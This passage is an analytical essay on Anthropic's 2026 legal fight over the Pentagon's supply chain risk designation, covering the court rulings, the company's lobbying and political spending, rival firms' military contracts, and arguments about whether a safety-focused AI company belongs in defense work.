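In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority that included Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under section 4713. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

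The wording of the two statutes explains some of the difference. It is easier to call a domestic company "any person" than "an adversary", and a vendor that trains a model to refuse certain tasks arguably "manipulates" the model's design, even without secrecy or malice. But "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and it can be read as covering only similar misconduct. Henderson read the statute more narrowly, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, which appears to be an error.

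Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a supply chain law. Almost any software with a built-in restriction its buyer dislikes could qualify as a risk under the majority's reading. The majority's evidence was also weak in one respect, since the CDC refusals Lin examined did not come from Claude Gov.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which differences in wording cannot explain. Both accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected, so the question was whether it had caused the blacklisting. Katsas relied on the timeline, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it the 2025 agreement and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the contract term.

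Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years while clearing the company for classified work, and it mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. Lin was also reviewing more than Katsas was, including Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which attacked a "radical left" company and its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation.

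The timing alone cannot settle the question, because Amodei made his refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. The memorandum is better evidence, and it supports Lin's view. Katsas makes a stronger point in noting that Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term. Had Amodei accepted it on 27 February, the Pentagon would probably not have blacklisted the company, whatever he had said in public. But government lawyers weakened that point when they argued to Lin that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever its contract allowed, since signing would not have removed the risk if they were right.

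The courts also split over whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing. Lin held that it should have had notice and a chance to reply before the blacklisting, because the Pentagon had shown no emergency. Katsas thought prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough.

### The appeal and the removal of Claude

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,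 thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such petitions. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one person, Thayer, filed in support of the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former senior national security officials, former secretaries of the armed services together with retired senior officers, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. The American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported the company. The former officials' support is the most relevant here because it shows that some people once responsible for national security did not think the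 designation was necessary to protect it.

For now, Anthropic is barred from Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. They may use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies can buy it. Lin's judgment was still in effect after the D.C. Circuit ruled, but it does not lift the designation under section 4713. A win on rehearing could remove that designation, though the Pentagon would still not have to buy from Anthropic.

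It is much less clear how far the Pentagon has removed Claude. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude off its systems. But government lawyers told Lin during the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. According to April press reports cited in Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The 180 days ran out in early September, but by then Lin's injunction had complicated the order. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the removal is complete.

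### The council's part in the dispute

There is no public evidence that the council took part in the dispute. Lin's judgment covers the negotiation in detail but never mentions the council. The people acting for Anthropic in it are executives: Amodei; Sarah Heck, the head of policy, who attended the meeting with Hegseth; and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, who gave sworn evidence about the technology. Neither the council nor any member speaking on its behalf is known to have made a statement on the dispute.

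Council members may have taken part in the dispute as individuals. A group described as "former senior national security officials" filed a brief for Anthropic in March and again in April, and several council members would fit that description. The D.C. Circuit and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse list the brief under the group's name without naming the signatories, so neither listing shows whether a council member signed it.

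The council's absence from the court record is only weak evidence that it was inactive. The government assembled most of that record from its own files, where private advice to Amodei would not appear. Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and Fonzone, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, were obvious people to consult about Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic has not said whether it consulted them.

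## Washington politics, rival companies and the case for and against

Anthropic had already annoyed the White House before it named the council. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May that officials had met and complained that the company had hired people from the Biden administration. They named Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. A third former Biden official, Ben Buchanan, was advising Anthropic while opposing the Trump administration's plan to let Gulf states buy advanced AI chips.

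Anthropic was also lobbying Congress against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a priority for the administration. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's budget bill, so Anthropic was hardly alone in opposing it, but most technology companies were trying to win the administration's favor at the time.

In June 2025 Anthropic nearly hired a Republican to run its government relations, but then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, whom The Information described as a veteran of the Obama administration. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, described her as a career diplomat who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Both descriptions can be true of a career official, which is a reason to be careful with arguments about Anthropic's politics that are based on its employees' past jobs.

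Complaints about Anthropic continued after the council's launch. Three weeks later, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing vague rules selectively for political reasons. However, the restriction had long been in effect and was not created for this administration.

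### The exchange with David Sacks

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the quarrel public on 14 October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who regulate it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it could follow easily and its competitors could not.

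The next day, a Bloomberg columnist suggested that the White House was targeting Anthropic for its principles. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes Sacks' reply that the company had consistently positioned itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". This accusation was different from the first, because a company can oppose a president without seeking rules that favor it, and vice versa.

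Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied to the charges of partisanship and regulatory capture on 21 October. On partisanship, he listed Anthropic's federal contracts, its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan and his attendance at an energy summit with the president. On regulatory capture, he pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups, which are among its most important customers.

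Amodei's statement is also the best evidence that the council had a political use. To show that Anthropic hires from both parties, he mentioned that its advisory council "includes senior former Trump administration officials". Kahn later counted Roy Blunt's seat, along with steps the company took after the Pentagon dispute, among Anthropic's efforts to become more acceptable to Trump's Washington. However, Blunt had joined about six months before the blacklisting. Reuters, in a report carried by New India Abroad, wrote that the council's aim was to "deepen ties" with Washington and allied governments.

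None of these sources shows that Anthropic set up the council to placate the White House. The timing fits that motive, but it fits a commercial one equally well, since Anthropic had signed its Pentagon agreement a month earlier. The choice of members counts against the political motive. Five of the eleven had served mainly with Democrats and none had worked in Trump's second administration, and a company that mainly wanted to please him would probably have chosen differently.

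### Lobbying and political money in 2026

Harrison Fields, who was deputy White House press secretary in the second Trump administration until August 2025, had been working quietly for Anthropic since that year as a consultant, not a council member, according to The Daily Beast. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm known for helping clients deal with Trump's circle.

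Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, up from $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter it spent nearly $2 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI, $3.57 million for Google and $5.99 million for Meta. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards. They also worked on Pentagon procurement and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, two subjects close to the council's own.

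Anthropic spent far more on political causes. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a rival group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

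A spokesman said that Anthropic had restricted its first $20 million to educating the public about AI policy, according to a press article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on elections. In April Anthropic also formed a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which passes voluntary employee contributions to candidates of both parties. Each employee can give at most $5,000 a year, so the committee is likely to be a minor part of the company's political spending.

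The administration was also inconsistent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the supply chain risk designation and use Mythos. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of the same model for general customers, after a way around Fable's safeguards was found. The order banned foreign use, even by Anthropic's noncitizen employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone.

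Amodei had refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts called for the controls to be lifted, arguing that the flaw exposed no capability that other models lacked. Amodei then left the talks to colleagues. Anthropic sent technical staff to meet the government's cybersecurity officials and put Heck and Tom Brown, a co-founder, in charge of negotiating with the White House. Kahn's account of these talks names no council member. On 26 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would relax the controls on Mythos.

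In August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who later led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He is established in law and diplomacy and has no special tie to Trump, so his appointment is more like the choice of council members than the hiring of Ballard. In October, after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation, Anthropic was still recruiting staff for defense sales, which suggests that it expected to win the Pentagon back as a customer.

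### What rival companies did

In August 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a national security advisory council, and neither appears to have announced one since. Both had other ties to the military, some stronger than an advisory seat. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. His seat gives him a vote on company decisions, which members of Anthropic's council don't have. Meta brought in Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to help lead its AI strategy.

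Rivals also loosened their rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors that November, and in February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Anthropic was loosening its own rules through contract exceptions, though it kept more of its restrictions.

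The Pentagon spread its business among several suppliers. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each received an award in July 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform in December with Google's Gemini as the first model, and later agreed to add models from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's advantage was on classified networks, where it had little competition because it had started early.

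OpenAI moved into that market on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". On 2 March it added stronger wording on surveillance.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
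| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Military use allowed, apart from the two limits | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
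| Control after delivery | None on classified systems | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards in the cloud |

OpenAI's conditions differ from Anthropic's on weapons, although Tom's Hardware called the two companies' conditions "functionally identical". OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it adds little to the Pentagon's own prohibitions. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date but elsewhere refers only to "applicable law".

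OpenAI relies more on engineering. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud-only limit rules out a drone that carries the model and operates without a connection. It may not prevent a model in a data center from choosing targets for connected weapons, and for that case OpenAI depends on its safeguards and on the cleared staff who monitor the system.

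On surveillance, the amended contract comes close to what Anthropic wanted. Its restrictions cover location records and other personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant, the kind of legal gap that worried Amodei. The contract also bars the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services unless they sign a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

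The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. Officials feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, though the company had no access to the deployed model. They then accepted OpenAI, which keeps control of its live safeguards and can update them. Perhaps they trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about having the words "all lawful purposes" in the contract. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

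Amodei was less generous in a message to employees that leaked in March. He wrote that OpenAI had colluded in "safety theater" and that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump". He later apologised for the tone. Political donations did separate the two companies, since Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has become the largest single donor to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political fund.

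### Should a safety-minded company do this work?

Anthropic's argument for government work starts with competition from China. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, presented Anthropic to a Senate subcommittee as contributing to the American side. Amodei has said that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. The argument is that if authoritarian states will use AI in their armies and intelligence services anyway, a careful company that refuses to help democracies weakens those democracies without making AI safer. If the company takes part, it can learn what agencies want and attach conditions. OpenAI justifies its own contract similarly.

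The nuclear classifier is the best example of this working, because Anthropic could not have built it without the government's knowledge of weapons. The record on military use is less encouraging. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. A supplier can shape a customer's behaviour only while it is hard to replace, and when Anthropic insisted on its conditions, the Pentagon signed with a competitor the same day.

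Still, Anthropic's refusal may have changed the terms for other companies. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause three days after signing, while customers were leaving ChatGPT for Claude in protest. OpenAI attributes the change to its discussions with the Pentagon, but it would probably have had less reason to reopen the contract if Anthropic had quietly accepted the original demand.

The objection that private firms should not set rules for public bodies applies to this argument too, and Compact saw Amodei's claim to act in the public interest as an extension of power that technology companies already had. Anthropic's reasoning leaves it open to this objection, because it supports democratic governments for being democratic but won't let American law decide how much surveillance is too much. These positions are compatible if democracies are safer than their rivals but can still abuse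 AI. A company that believes this needs advice on how agencies misuse their powers as well as on what they want to buy, but the council offers little advice on misuse apart from Fonzone's legal experience.

### Has the security establishment absorbed Anthropic?

Critics on the left think the influence runs the other way. Jacob Davis, who objected to Fontaine's seat on the Trust, argued in Jacobin that the merger also includes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. He cited Fontaine's post as North American director of the Trilateral Commission, a private club of officials, executives and academics, and recalled the commission's 1975 report *The Crisis of Democracy*, which Noam Chomsky attacked at the time. On this view, Anthropic chooses advisers who already share the agencies' outlook, so nobody has to bribe or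 coerce the company.

A fifty-year-old report is weak evidence of how Fontaine would vote on a director in 2026. The council is better evidence for Davis's argument than the Trust is, since all eleven members spent important parts of their careers in government and Anthropic asked them to help find more uses for its models there. Anthropic's ties to government also predate the council. The American Conservative, a magazine of the anti-interventionist right, drew attention to a leaked booklet that the researcher Jack Poulson uncovered in 2023. It listed Anthropic representatives at a closed workshop with senior CIA officials, arranged partly through the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Kuiken now advises.

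The most serious evidence for this argument comes from the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a targeting platform that runs Claude. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that he did not know what part Claude had played. He said this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

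Nothing public shows that Claude selected the school. But if Amodei does not know what Claude did, he also cannot know how carefully anyone checked its work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers share that work and planners prepare targets in advance, so this pace does not prove that the review was careless, but it shows that requiring human approval gives little protection by itself. An officer who approves a long machine-generated list satisfies the letter of Anthropic's limit, and Anthropic cannot find out whether the officer did more than approve it.

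The strongest reply to Davis is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, risking several billion dollars of revenue. A company that the security establishment had fully absorbed would have signed the contract, as OpenAI did. Yet the refusal covered only two uses. Anthropic was willing to go on supporting intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and targeting, and Amodei said so proudly. Davis's title, which calls Anthropic "part of" the establishment, is therefore easier to defend than any claim that the establishment controls the company.

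### Is Anthropic partisan, or protecting its market?

The case that Anthropic is partisan rests mostly on the politics of its leaders and staff. Dario Amodei reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris, and Daniela Amodei donated to Harris's campaign. In March 2025 the company took its legal work away from two law firms that had settled with Trump. Fox News listed employees who had worked for Schumer, for Jay Inslee when he was a Democratic congressman, and for the 2020 Biden campaign. Sacks brought up the Biden hires again on 1 March 2026, two days after the blacklisting, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that shares his view.

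Anthropic's leaders clearly preferred Harris, but there is weaker evidence that this preference determined company policy. Anthropic employs Republicans, including its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. It opposed the ban on state laws, as did nearly every Republican senator. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, noted that the challenge to the Pentagon's designation won support from OpenAI, Microsoft and conservative technology experts who mostly agree with Trump on AI. The council is weak evidence on this question because Anthropic chose its members when it already had a reason to look bipartisan.

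The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because the laws Anthropic supports out of sincere fear of AI often also serve its commercial interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Anthropic already published safety protocols before California required them, so SB 53 changed little for it. It also wants restrictions on selling chips to China, which would hold back some of its competitors.

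The exemption in SB 53 answers the part of the charge about startups, though a larger company or a well-funded developer of open models could still find such rules a burden. Anthropic's behavior toward the government also doesn't fit a capture strategy well. A company that wanted favorable treatment from federal regulators had good reason to flatter the president, as Anthropic's competitors did. Albergotti suggested that Anthropic's approach might help it in the long term, both with the next administration and in recruiting researchers. So far the approach has worked against the company, since the government used its powers in June 2026 to restrict a leading AI model made by Anthropic.
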